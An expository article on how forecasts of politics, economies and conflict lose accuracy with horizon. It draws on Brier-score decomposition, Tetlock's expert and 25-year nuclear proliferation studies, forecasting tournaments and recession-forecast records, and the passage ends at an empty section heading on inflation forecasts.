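# Limits to Predicting Social, Economic and Strategic Systems

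## What a limit to prediction is and how forecasts are scored

Forecasters of politics, economies and conflict assign probabilities to future events such as an election result, a recession, a border change or an opponent's next move. Their forecasts tend to be less accurate for events further in the future, and some error remains however hard the forecaster thinks. A limit to prediction is the best accuracy anyone could reach on a question with given facts and a given amount of work. Much of the vocabulary for measuring it comes from meteorology, where people have argued about how to score forecasts since the 1880s.

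Prediction requires both facts and analysis. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (Yan and Rahal, 2024) opens with a passage from 1814 in which Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect for which nothing would be uncertain, because it would know every force and position in nature and be vast enough to analyse them all. Real forecasters fall short on both counts. When a forecast fails, it helps to ask whether the answer followed from what the forecaster already knew or a needed fact was missing, because more thought can help only in the first case.

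### Coins and digits of pi

The usual measure is the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) over all questions. Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, whatever happens.

Take a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Such coins are realistic if one spins them on a table instead of tossing them; Schneier on Security's *Non-Randomness in Coin Flipping* (2009) mentions spun coins that fall tails-up 80% of the time. A forecaster who says "70% heads" loses 0.09 on the 70% of spins that come up heads and 0.49 on the rest, which averages to 0.21. Saying 50% costs 0.25, and saying "heads, certainly" costs 0.30. In general, if the true frequency is $q$ and the forecaster says $p$, the expected score is

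$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero when $p = q$. At that point, further thought about the coin leaves the expected score at 0.21.

A forecaster asked whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd can sensibly answer 50% before doing any calculation, which scores 0.25. After calculating the digit, the forecaster can score 0. This improvement requires no new observations, because the definition of pi already fixes the digit.

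Ordinary probability theory has trouble expressing the 50%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains why, using the claim that this same digit is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from 1+1=2, as every mathematical truth does, and the probability axioms require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a consequence as of its premise. An ideal Bayesian would therefore have to be certain of the digit without calculating it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term "logical uncertainty" for being unsure what one's own beliefs imply. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the axioms with a weaker requirement. They treat the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and require that no trader with an efficient algorithm can make unlimited profits against them at bounded risk. A reasoner who meets this requirement eventually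 gives about 10% to "this digit is a 7" for distant digits, if no shortcut for guessing them exists.

A digit of pi can be random for one observer and predictable for another with a faster computer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines "time-bounded entropy" as the amount of information in some data that stays unpredictable for an observer with a given amount of computing power. More computing power lowers the time-bounded entropy of the digits of pi, but not that of a record of coin spins.

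Someone who can measure the launch can forecast the coin better. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2023) describes the standard physical model, in which a coin obeys Newtonian mechanics and a flip seems random only because small variations in the starting conditions decide which face comes up. The statistician Persi Diaconis had Harvard engineers build a mechanical flipper, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reported that a coin launched in exactly the same way landed in exactly the same way. Suppose an observer with a good camera can name the right face nine times in ten and forecasts 90% or 10% accordingly. The observer's expected score on the 70% coin is 0.09, and with perfect measurement it would be 0.

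Roulette is a real example of this. Casinos traditionally accept bets for a while after the ball starts moving, and Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, used that window to time the ball and the wheel. On a casino-grade wheel, they demonstrated an expected return of at least 18%, whereas random bets lose 2.7% on average.

### Irreducible for whom?

Irreducible error is the error that remains in the best possible forecast from a given body of information. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, give the standard derivation. They group together all the cases that look identical to the forecaster. The best forecast for every member of a group is the group's average outcome, and the spread of outcomes around that average is irreducible error. Any gap between the actual forecast and the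 group average adds further error, which they call learning error. A better algorithm can remove learning error, but reducing irreducible error requires changing the task, for instance by measuring something new that splits the groups more finely.

On this definition, the 70% coin has an irreducible error of 0.21 for someone who knows only its long-run frequency, and 0.09 for the observer with the camera. Yan and Rahal say that "unpredictable" should always come with "from this information". They call the randomness that no research could ever remove "aleatoric", and argue that nobody can know how much of today's error is aleatoric, since nobody knows what data will become collectible or how good the algorithms will get. They are right, but the definition relative to available information is still the useful one for most purposes, since a finance ministry, for example, has to set a budget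 on the data it has now.

A question is information-limited if the facts needed to answer it are unavailable, so more thinking does not help, as with the coin without the camera. It is computation-limited if the answer follows from available facts but takes work to derive, as with the digit of pi.

### Taking the Brier score apart

Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure. The two scales still cause confusion. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) defines the score as Brier did, but its worked example gives 0.16 for a sum that comes to 0.32. Brier scores from different studies are directly comparable only if they use the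 same scale.

Brier's own illustration used ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 on the modern scale, the same as for the coin. The actual forecasts scored about 0.095. To see where such an improvement comes from, sort the forecasts by stated probability. Let $n_k$ be the number of times the forecaster said $p_k$, let $\bar o_k$ be how often the event then happened, and let $\bar o$ be the overall base rate across all $N$ forecasts. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that

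$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (p_k - \bar o_k)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\bar o(1-\bar o)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k (\bar o_k - \bar o)^2}_{\text{resolution}}.$$

The calibration term is zero if events given 80% happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, which the forecaster can't change. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate cases where the event happens from those where it doesn't. For the 70% coin, uncertainty is 0.21. Someone who says 70% every time has perfect calibration and no resolution. The observer with the camera says 90% on three quarters of the spins and 10% on the rest, which gives a resolution of 0.75 × 0.2² + 0.25 × 0.6² = 0.12 and a score of 0.21 − 0.12 = 0.09.

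Poor calibration is comparatively easy to fix. If events given a 90% chance keep happening 70% of the time, anyone can relabel those forecasts as 70%. Zhu and Ebert point out that no such statistical correction improves resolution. Knowing more does improve it, as *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proves for a wide class of scores that includes Brier's.

Real forecasts of nuclear proliferation show the same pattern. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues asked people which countries would become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years, and they report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and non-specialists 0.057. Calibration was nearly identical (0.002 and 0.003), but the specialists' resolution was 0.046, against 0.023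 for the others. Almost all of the specialists' advantage therefore came from distinguishing likely proliferators from unlikely ones. The sample was small, with 15 specialists over the two rounds. We also can't tell from resolution alone whether the specialists knew more facts or inferred more from the same facts, because calculating a digit of pi also raises resolution without adding any new facts.

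### "No better than chance"

A forecast has skill if it beats a baseline. "Chance" can refer to at least three baselines: forecasting a 50% probability, forecasting the base rate, or predicting no change. For a rare event, forecasting the base rate scores almost the same as predicting no change, and forecasting 50% scores far worse than either.

In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for 18 districts. Murphy (1996) reconstructs the counts in *The Finley Affair*. Finley predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times. He predicted no tornado 2,703 times and was wrong 23 times. Overall, 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Within two months G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time.

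Brier scores, calculated from the same counts, add something to the story:

| Forecast | Correct | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | – | 0.2500 |
| Finley's yes/no forecasts, read as 100% and 0% | 96.6% | 0.0339 |
| "No tornado" every time | 98.2% | 0.0182 |
| The base rate (1.8%) every time | – | 0.0179 |
| Finley's forecasts, relabelled as 28% and 0.85% | – | 0.0153 |

Finley's forecasts score far better than the 50% baseline but worse than "never". If each of his two kinds of forecast is replaced with the frequency of tornadoes that followed it, they beat every baseline in the table. This replacement uses hindsight, so it overstates his skill somewhat. He did know something about tornadoes but stated it with far too much confidence, and the percentage of correct forecasts shows neither fact.

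The base rate can also be too easy a baseline. In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert scored a climate model's forecasts of European summer temperature, using an extension of the Brier score to continuous quantities. The model's error was 0.14 degrees, compared with 0.22 for forecasts from the long-run record of summers and 0.18 for a simple rule based on the previous summer's temperature. Using the simple rule as the baseline instead of the long-run record roughly halves the model's apparent advantage.

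### The horizon at which skill runs out

The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and learning the outcome. Accuracy usually falls as the horizon lengthens, at rates that differ a lot between subjects. For example, Yan and Rahal note that a person's vote is easier to predict for the next election than for one three elections away. Skill reaches zero at the horizon where the expected score is no better than the baseline's.

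For a well-calibrated forecaster measured against the base rate, that is the point where resolution is zero and every forecast equals the base rate. The Brier score then equals the uncertainty term, which is 0.25 only if the event happens half the time; for an event with a 10% base rate, it is 0.09. An overconfident forecaster reaches zero skill sooner and then falls below it, though the forecasts may still contain useful information, as Finley's did. A measured horizon therefore depends on the particular forecasters as well as the subject.

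Skill measured against a forecast of "no change" can even grow with the horizon. In the proliferation study, forecasters as a whole scored 0.03 at five years, far better than the 0.25 expected from chance but slightly worse than the 0.02 for "no change". Only one of the 42 five-year questions had resolved as a change, so forecasters had almost no room to improve on the status quo. At 25 years their error had risen to 0.07, but the error of "no change" had risen to 0.12, so their forecasts were less accurate than at five years but more skilful relative to that baseline. A claim that forecasts "fall to chance" after some number of years therefore means little without a stated variable and baseline.

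### What more thinking buys

The value of extra thinking is how much it reduces expected error. A calibrated forecaster who now gives an event probability $p$ expects a score of $p(1-p)$. After more thought they will give some probability $p'$, which they can't foresee but which must average out at $p$, since otherwise they should already have changed their forecast. The expected score is then $p(1-p) - \text{Var}(p')$, so the value of the thinking is the variance of the forecast it will produce.

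For the digit of pi, $p'$ will be 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the variance is 0.25 and thinking removes all of the error. For the coin of known bias, $p'$ will still be 70%, so the variance and the value of thinking are both zero. The same is true of any purely information-limited question once the forecaster has stated the best probability the facts support, because only new facts could then change the forecast.

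Most real questions involve both kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster knows that a coin favours one side by 70 to 30, considers either side equally likely to be the favoured one, and has an unopened file of a thousand past spins. The forecast now is 50%, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Reading the file will move the forecast to 70% or 30% and reduce the expected error by 0.04, to 0.21. Reducing it further would require new information, such as camera footage of the spin being forecast.

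Forecasting tournaments give a rough sense of the same mixture in politics. Mellers and colleagues ran the winning team in a series of tournaments sponsored by IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community. The series had over 500 questions on subjects like leadership changes and international negotiations. They credit part of the team's success to training in probabilistic reasoning, which mostly teaches method. But the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts, and much of updating is taking in news.

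If forecasters' scores improve when they have more time but no new facts, some of their error was computation-limited. A lack of improvement is much weaker evidence that computation was not the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues hold that a good reasoner working on a hard problem should expect to become more accurate, but the gain need not arrive steadily. Someone halfway through calculating a digit of pi may still have no better answer than 50%.

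## How geopolitical forecasts lose accuracy with time

The claim that political forecasts become no more accurate than chance within a few years goes back to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Some people also cite the book for the stronger claim that experts know nothing useful about the future. Tetlock has since objected to that reading and published forecasts that reach much further ahead.

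### Expert Political Judgment

From the mid-1980s, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). The experts were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists whose work involved some forecasting. A typical question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. Collins gives two examples in *Expert Political judgment*. One was whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. The other was whether GDP growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The answers became known one, three or five years later.

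Tetlock compared the experts with several baselines. The most famous is a chimpanzee throwing darts, which represents giving each outcome the same probability. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better than the chimpanzee and slightly worse than a rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models outperformed the experts and these baselines. *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) identifies them as autoregressive distributed lag models, which predict a variable from its own past values and those of related variables. Some of the experts' error was therefore avoidable, since past data alone supported better forecasts.

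The average also combines two groups of experts with different results. Those who relied on one big idea and were very sure of themselves, whom Tetlock calls hedgehogs, did worse than random guessing. Foxes, who drew on many sources and hedged their answers, did better than random guessing and sometimes better than the extrapolation rule.

The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Tetlock judged the experts too harshly. The study's design gives this some support. It compared the experts with random guessing among three answers already chosen as plausible, so they got no credit for knowing which outcomes to rule out.

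Tetlock and Gardner say in *Superforecasting* that the experts Tetlock studied found it easiest to beat chance on questions one year out, and that their accuracy approached chance at three to five years. The popular claim about this decline seems to originate here. The finding is an average over many kinds of question, and Tetlock and colleagues later added that the rate of decline depended on the region, the period and the variable. Experts had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Tetlock and colleagues also deny that the study showed forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile, because it had "no data bearing directly on that controversy".

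These statements are compatible because the average expert can be near chance at five years even if some variables become unpredictable within months and others remain predictable decades ahead. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock said that using the book as a reason to ignore experts on Brexit was a "somewhat dangerous misreading".

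### Twenty-five years ahead

The nuclear proliferation forecasts of 1988 and 1997 were a side project of this study. Few people expected to find any skill 25 years ahead, so Tetlock asked such questions only sporadically. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and each group considered 21 candidate countries. A country counted as a declared nuclear power only after a test explosion. The 1997 group also considered 40 possible border changes and secessions over the same three horizons.

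By 2022 the answers were in. Five of the 42 nuclear questions (12%) and nine of the 40 border questions (23%) had ended in a change. Tetlock and colleagues give these Brier scores:

| Topic and horizon | Cases that changed | Base-rate forecast | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear status, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
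| Nuclear status, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasting "no change" in every case gets a Brier score equal to the share of cases that changed, so it would have scored 0.23 on borders at 25 years.

Specialists clearly outperformed non-specialists on nuclear status but not on borders, where specialists averaged 0.097 over the three horizons and non-specialists 0.092, a difference well within the noise. Error also grew faster on borders, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002 for nuclear status. The paper describes this as 2.5 times as fast, but the slopes are so heavily rounded that the true ratio could be anywhere from just under two to almost four.

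Part of that growth in error occurs because more countries change over 25 years than over five, which makes the outcomes harder for anyone to guess. The error of the base-rate forecast rose by 0.08 on both topics, compared with 0.09 for border forecasters and only 0.03 for nuclear specialists. Border forecasters had about a third less error than the base-rate forecast at five years, but only about an eighth less at 25 years. Nuclear specialists still had half the error of the base-rate forecast at 25 years. These comparisons put the forecasters at some disadvantage, because the base-rate forecast uses the frequencies that occurred, which nobody could have known in 1997.

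One participant's reasoning from 1997 suggests why nuclear status was easier to forecast than border changes. This person thought that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred most of them. They expected India and Pakistan to declare themselves nuclear powers soon and thought North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. A weapons programme takes years, and states' motives for pursuing one tend to last. Tetlock and colleagues think a few questions would reproduce most of the specialists' forecasts, such as whether a state has an active programme and whether it perceives a threat to its existence. The causes of border changes were less visible, since several changes resulted from wars that hadn't started in 1997, such as Russia's wars with Georgia and Ukraine.

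Some of the error at 25 years came from poor use of facts that people already had. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance in the next five years and expects the risk to stay constant. The chance over 25 years is then

$$1 - (1 - 0.10)^5 \approx 41\%.$$

Most people whose initial forecast was 10% or more gave a lower long-range forecast than this formula implies. The nuclear specialists came closest to it. Averaging several people's forecasts also reduced error, most of all at 25 years. Averaging cancels random mistakes but adds no information the group didn't already have, so a typical individual's error at 25 years overstates how unpredictable the subject was.

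### How much weight 47 forecasters can bear

The whole result depends on three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea each count twice among the five nuclear events, once for each round of questions. Pakistan's 1998 test also counts again at each longer horizon. The paper's significance test treats 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

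Participants also worked under poor conditions. They spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. Better conditions might have produced better forecasts. But Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving topics to give forecasters a fair chance, and they concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period.

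They also tested how far the result depended on events that nearly happened. If Iran had acquired a bomb by 2008, the specialists' advantage would have been slightly larger, but a nuclear war would have reversed it. In 1997 specialists gave, on average, a 5% probability of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years and 11% within 25, while non-specialists gave 13% and 18%. If such a war had broken out in the first decade, the specialists would have scored 0.85 on these questions and the non-specialists 0.73, where lower is better. Nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the specialists judged the risk correctly or were lucky.

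The study also fitted curves to the scores and extrapolated them. The projected error for border forecasts reaches that of a constant 50% forecast just after 50 years, while the error for nuclear status stays below that level for a century. These projections deserve little weight, since the 50% baseline is easy to beat on rare events, and the border forecasters had already lost most of their advantage over the base rate by year 25. The fitted curve also rises towards 1 in the very long run, which would mean that forecasters eventually become certain and wrong.

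### Forecasts of less than a year

Much more data exist for short horizons. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the Good Judgment Project, which won the IARPA tournaments of 2011 to 2015. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019), the questions generally concerned events between a month and a year away. The organisers picked questions for which a reasonable probability lay between 10% and 90%, so they excluded near-certainties like the many in the nuclear study.

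The forecasters did far better than chance. Mellers and colleagues report that the project's combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 86% of cases. In the second year, giving equal odds to every option would have scored 0.53 on Brier's original scale, and the best individual, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14. The top 2% of forecasters each year were named "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept the title the next year, which would be very unlikely if their scores had been luck. The project also beat a prediction market of professional analysts by 25% to 30%. The analysts had access to classified information, but this evidently did not make up for differences in method.

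Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, analysed 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions and found that accuracy rose as the horizon shortened and information came in. Confidence rose at about the same rate, and forecasters were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points. Earlier forecasts were therefore less accurate mainly because forecasters were less able to distinguish events that would happen from those that would not, and their lower confidence largely reflected this.

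The rate of decline depended on who was forecasting. Over the four years, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This means much of the regular forecasters' error at 100 days was avoidable, and that skill on these questions lasted for at least most of a year. The tournament had hardly any questions with longer horizons, so its results can't show what happened after that.

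Its scores are not comparable with those of the long-range study, which included many easy questions, such as whether Sweden would declare itself a nuclear power. Lorch's 0.14 is about 0.07 on the modern scale, the same as the 1988 and 1997 forecasters' average on nuclear status 25 years ahead, but those forecasters were not as good as the best superforecaster.

### Why pooled forecasts seem not to decay

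The same problem affects forecasting websites. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 48,000 forecasts from Metaculus and 44,000 from PredictionBook, two sites used mostly by hobbyists. Horizons ranged from a day to ten years. The correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so forecasts made years ahead looked about as accurate as those made days ahead. On PredictionBook, forecasts made less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, and those made more than five years ahead averaged 0.140, which is slightly better.

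When forecasts seem more accurate at longer range, it is probably because long questions differ from short ones, not because people know more about the distant future. Suppose a site has two questions and lower scores are better. One question asks about a close vote next month, and forecasts made a month ahead score 0.20. The other asks whether a stable border will move within five years, and forecasts score 0.10 at five years and 0.04 in the final month. The average score is then 0.12 at one month and 0.10 at five years, when only the border question counts. Accuracy seems to improve with distance, even though forecasts on the border question were much worse at five years than at one month.

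Comparing forecasts on the same question avoids this, and niplav found that later forecasts were generally more accurate than earlier ones on both sites. Political forecasts on these platforms may therefore lose accuracy with time at a substantial rate that the pooled figures do not show.

Early resolution also distorts comparisons between short-range and long-range forecasts. A question such as "Will this government fall by 2030?" closes as soon as the government falls, but otherwise stays open until 2030. Surprises therefore tend to produce short horizons and bad scores, while uneventful questions produce long horizons and good scores, which makes distant forecasts look better in pooled data. Comparisons within a question are also affected, because "no" becomes an easier answer as less time remains for the event to happen. A cleaner test would use questions about the state of affairs on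 a fixed date, such as who will be in office on 1 January 2030, and repeat them every few months.

niplav also tried to estimate the horizon at which forecasts become no better than random guessing. The answers depended almost entirely on the choice of curve. For pooled forecasts they ranged from one day to 18 years. Within questions, the average horizon on Metaculus was 4.4 years with an exponential curve and more than 10²⁰ years with a logistic one. These data show that forecasts on a given question get worse with distance, but they don't locate the point where skill runs out.

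### Forecasting deaths in armed conflict

Contests for statistical models can control the horizon better, because every model forecasts the same quantity for the same months. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO, 2024) describes the entries to a contest that the ViEWS project ran in 2023 and 2024. By late June 2024, thirteen research teams had submitted models that forecast deaths in armed conflict for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. The teams also produced forecasts for 2018 to 2023, whose outcomes were already known. The organisers scored the entries against benchmark models.

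Each team had to supply a probability distribution instead of a single number. PRIO gives the example of a place where ten deaths are expected on average next month, with a small chance of 1,000. An average of ten could mean about ten deaths every month, or none in 99 months and 1,000 in the hundredth, and a government would prepare very differently for these two cases.

This is also why "no change" is a hard baseline to beat in forecasting conflict. Most places at peace this month will be at peace next month, and a long war usually continues, so repeating the latest figure is right or nearly right most of the time. A model can improve on it only where violence starts, stops or changes sharply. Those cases are rare, as tornadoes were for Finley, but they are the ones governments want to be warned about. *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review by the US think tank fp21, lists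 the usual inputs, such as type of government, economic development and recent conflict. Most of these change slowly, so they can identify countries at high risk for years at a time but are little help in predicting the month in which fighting will begin. Governments and armed groups also have reasons to conceal their plans.

### Which political variables stay predictable

The exact timing of political upheavals is the clearest example of a variable that cannot be predicted a year ahead. In December 2010 *The Economist* published its forecasts for 2011. Gardner and Tetlock found no hint in them of the revolts in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria, which all began within months, and they knew of no other forecaster who had predicted them. Intelligence analysts had often said that the region contained forces that could cause unrest. Because those forces had been present for decades, they gave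 reason to expect that some regime would probably fall eventually, but almost no reason to expect it in 2011 rather than 2005.

Forecasts of changes in leadership and policy lose accuracy less abruptly. The average expert in Tetlock's original study struggled to beat base rates on these questions at horizons of one to five years. Good forecasters in the IARPA tournaments showed clear skill on similar subjects at horizons of up to most of a year. Evidence for horizons between one and five years is thin and comes mostly from experts with little forecasting training or feedback. Kokotajlo thinks geopolitical events are somewhat predictable up to two years out and much harder to predict at five or more. That is plausible for changes in leadership and policy, though the data don't establish the two-year figure.

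Borders kept much of their predictability at ten years but little at 25. Nuclear status was still predictable at 25 years, at least for specialists and in the only period tested. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that national rankings by GDP, life expectancy or corruption might also suit long-range forecasting, but consider it far-fetched that anyone could name the US president 25 years ahead.

The claim that political forecasts fall to chance after about a year is wrong as a general rule. It roughly holds for the dates of sudden events, and it may hold for some forecasts of leaders and policies when an average expert is compared with the base rate. Forecasts of variables that depend on slow programmes and lasting motives can be useful decades ahead, although they are accurate mostly because little changes. Identifying the few countries that will change is harder, but the specialists managed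 it for nuclear weapons. They gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't.

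## How economic forecasts lose accuracy with time

Economic forecasts are easier to test than political ones because forecasters predict the same few quantities every quarter at several fixed horizons. Economists can therefore look for the horizon at which a forecast stops being more accurate than the variable's long-run average. That horizon is about half a year for output growth and several years for some other variables. A few features of an economy are fairly predictable decades ahead.

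### Testing a forecast against the average

Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, call a forecast's advantage over the average its "content". For forecasts made $s$ periods ahead, it is

$$C(s) = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error of the forecast}}{\text{mean squared error of always forecasting the average}}.$$

Content is therefore skill with the average as the baseline, and the content horizon is the point beyond which it is zero or negative.

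A small positive content could be luck, so Breitung and Knüppel (2018) developed two statistical tests in *How far can we forecast?*. The variance test checks whether the squared error is smaller than the variance of the outcomes by more than chance would explain. The correlation test checks whether high forecasts tend to accompany high outcomes, so a forecaster who is always one point too optimistic can still pass it. Breitung and Knüppel start with the current quarter, move ahead one quarter at a time and stop when the forecasts fail the test.

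A forecaster who knows nothing specific about a distant quarter should predict the average, just as they should give the base rate for a yes-or-no event. Professional forecasters roughly do this. Their forecasts of US inflation during 2016 differed at short horizons but settled at about 2.3% at longer ones, close to the 2.27% average for the period studied.

### Growth, inflation and interest rates

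Breitung and Knüppel applied the tests to surveys by the firm Consensus Economics, using the average forecast for each of the G7 countries and the euro area. The data ran from 1996 to 2016, with horizons of up to six quarters. The median results across countries were:

| Variable | Variance test | Correlation test |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, quarter on quarter | 1.5 quarters | 2 quarters |
| Consumer price inflation, year on year | 3 quarters | 3 quarters |
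| Private consumption growth, quarter on quarter | 0.5 quarters | 3 quarters |
| Change in the three-month interest rate | 2 quarters | 2 quarters |

The three-quarter horizon for inflation overstates how well forecasters can predict price changes. Year-on-year inflation adds up four quarterly price changes, so the figure for two quarters ahead already includes last quarter's change, which forecasters know, and the current quarter's, which they partly know. This alone produces a horizon of two or three quarters, even if forecasters can't predict future price changes at all.

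Knowing about a future event can keep forecasts informative further ahead, as Japan's inflation forecasts show. Breitung and Knüppel first left out periods affected by large changes in Japan's value-added tax, which the government had announced well ahead. When they included those periods, the forecasts stayed informative at all six quarterly horizons, because the forecasters knew that a tax rise was coming.

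Using statistical models on US and Canadian data from 1969 to 2004, Galbraith and Tkacz found much longer horizons for some variables. Forecasts of inflation still had content at 36 months, the longest horizon they tried for that variable, and forecasts of the US trade and government balances had content for about four years. For the inflation-adjusted US three-month interest rate, content fell below 10% after four months but stayed above 2% for 30 months. Forecasts of GDP growth had content for two quarters at most, and forecasts of US industrial production for one month.

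Part of the disagreement about inflation probably comes from the baseline, the average that forecasts are compared with. US inflation was high in the 1970s and much lower by the 1990s, so the average over the whole period describes neither era well. A forecaster who expects inflation to stay near its recent rate can beat that average for years. Galbraith and Tkacz warn that such a shift may have exaggerated their inflation horizons. From 1996 to 2016 inflation was steadier, and the average was harder to beat. They add that models forecasting changes in inflation, instead of its level, would show very short horizons.

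How far ahead forecasts of growth remain informative also depends on how growth is defined. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier studies that found horizons of four to six quarters for growth over a whole year, compared with one or two for growth in a single quarter. Annual growth depends partly on quarters that are already over when the forecaster makes the prediction.

More data did not extend these horizons much. *Forecasting Some Low-Predictability Time Series Using Diffusion Indices* (Brisson, Campbell and Galbraith, 2003) compressed many economic series into a few common factors and used them to forecast output and investment. This reduced errors at short horizons, but Galbraith and Tkacz report that the content horizon hardly moved. This suggests that the standard economic statistics contain little information about growth more than half a year ahead, though other information might still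 help.

The tests can also miss weak predictability. In one of Breitung and Knüppel's simulations, the variable was slightly predictable at least four periods ahead, but the tests detected this in only 1% to 3% of runs and usually gave a horizon of one period. The missed predictability was of little practical use, because the model's forecasts were less accurate than the average from the second period onwards. A horizon of two quarters therefore means that any predictability beyond that point was too small to detect. The 2018 tests also calculated the average from the outcomes themselves, which gave it some benefit of hindsight. Breitung and Knüppel's published version (2021) adds tests against an average that uses only past data.

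Economists often publish forecasts beyond these horizons. In a sample of about 80 studies, Galbraith and Tkacz found that the median study of US GDP forecast up to eight quarters ahead, and one forecast 40. According to the Bundesbank's *The trouble with predictions* (2018), since 2016 staff of the euro area's central banks have published projections up to three years ahead. Such forecasts can still help someone who needs a number for a budget, but forecasters should say that the best available number for quarterly growth this far ahead is close to the average.

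### Recessions

The average is least useful when growth departs sharply from it. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) covers growth forecasts for 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. It defines a recession as any year in which output fell, which gives 153 recessions in 1,306 country-years, or 12%. A recession counts as foreseen if the average private forecast was for output to fall.

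The table adds a Brier score, calculated from their counts by treating each forecast as a definite yes or no. The last two columns give the average overestimate of growth in recession years, in percentage points.

| Date of forecast | Recessions foreseen | False alarms | Brier score | Private error | IMF error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 | 0.119 | 5.85 | 5.85 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 | 0.120 | 4.82 | 5.15 |
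| April of the recession year | 84 | 27 | 0.074 | 2.01 | 1.94 |
| October of the recession year | 118 | 33 | 0.052 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

A forecaster who always said "no recession" would have scored 0.117. The actual forecasters did slightly worse than that in both months of the year before and much better by the following April, when the recession had often already begun.

Forecasters did have some information about recessions a year ahead. They predicted only 13 at that point, so the five successes mean that 38% of their warnings were right, about three times the base rate, although 13 is a small number. Someone who sees a 30% risk of recession should usually still forecast positive growth. The large errors in the last two columns are partly a result of selection, because even excellent forecasts will look too optimistic in years picked out because growth turned out badly.

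The way forecasters revised their forecasts is better evidence of avoidable error. Between April and October of the year before, they lowered their forecasts in 134 of the 153 cases, but by far too little. An and colleagues found that one revision tended to be followed by another in the same direction. Because these revisions were predictable, forecasters were not making full use of what they knew. They were also slow to recognise booms, and even in December of a boom year they expected about 1.5 percentage points less growth than occurred. An and colleagues take this as a sign that forecasters were reluctant to absorb good or bad news, though they also think missing information explains more of the failure than poor incentives.

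Forecasters often lack information about the present as well as the future. *MACROCAST* (Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar, 2026) notes that statisticians later revise the first estimate of annualized GDP growth by an average of more than one percentage point. A forecaster can therefore be unsure whether the economy is already shrinking.

The IMF did about as well as private forecasters, predicting six recessions in April of the year before they occurred and 81 by April of the year itself. Its record looks worse in a count by the economist Andrew Brigden, which starts in 1988 and covers more countries, including very small economies such as Nauru. In that count, the IMF was projecting fewer than a quarter of downturns by spring of the year they occurred (BNN Bloomberg, 2019).

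### Inflation forecasts and simple rules

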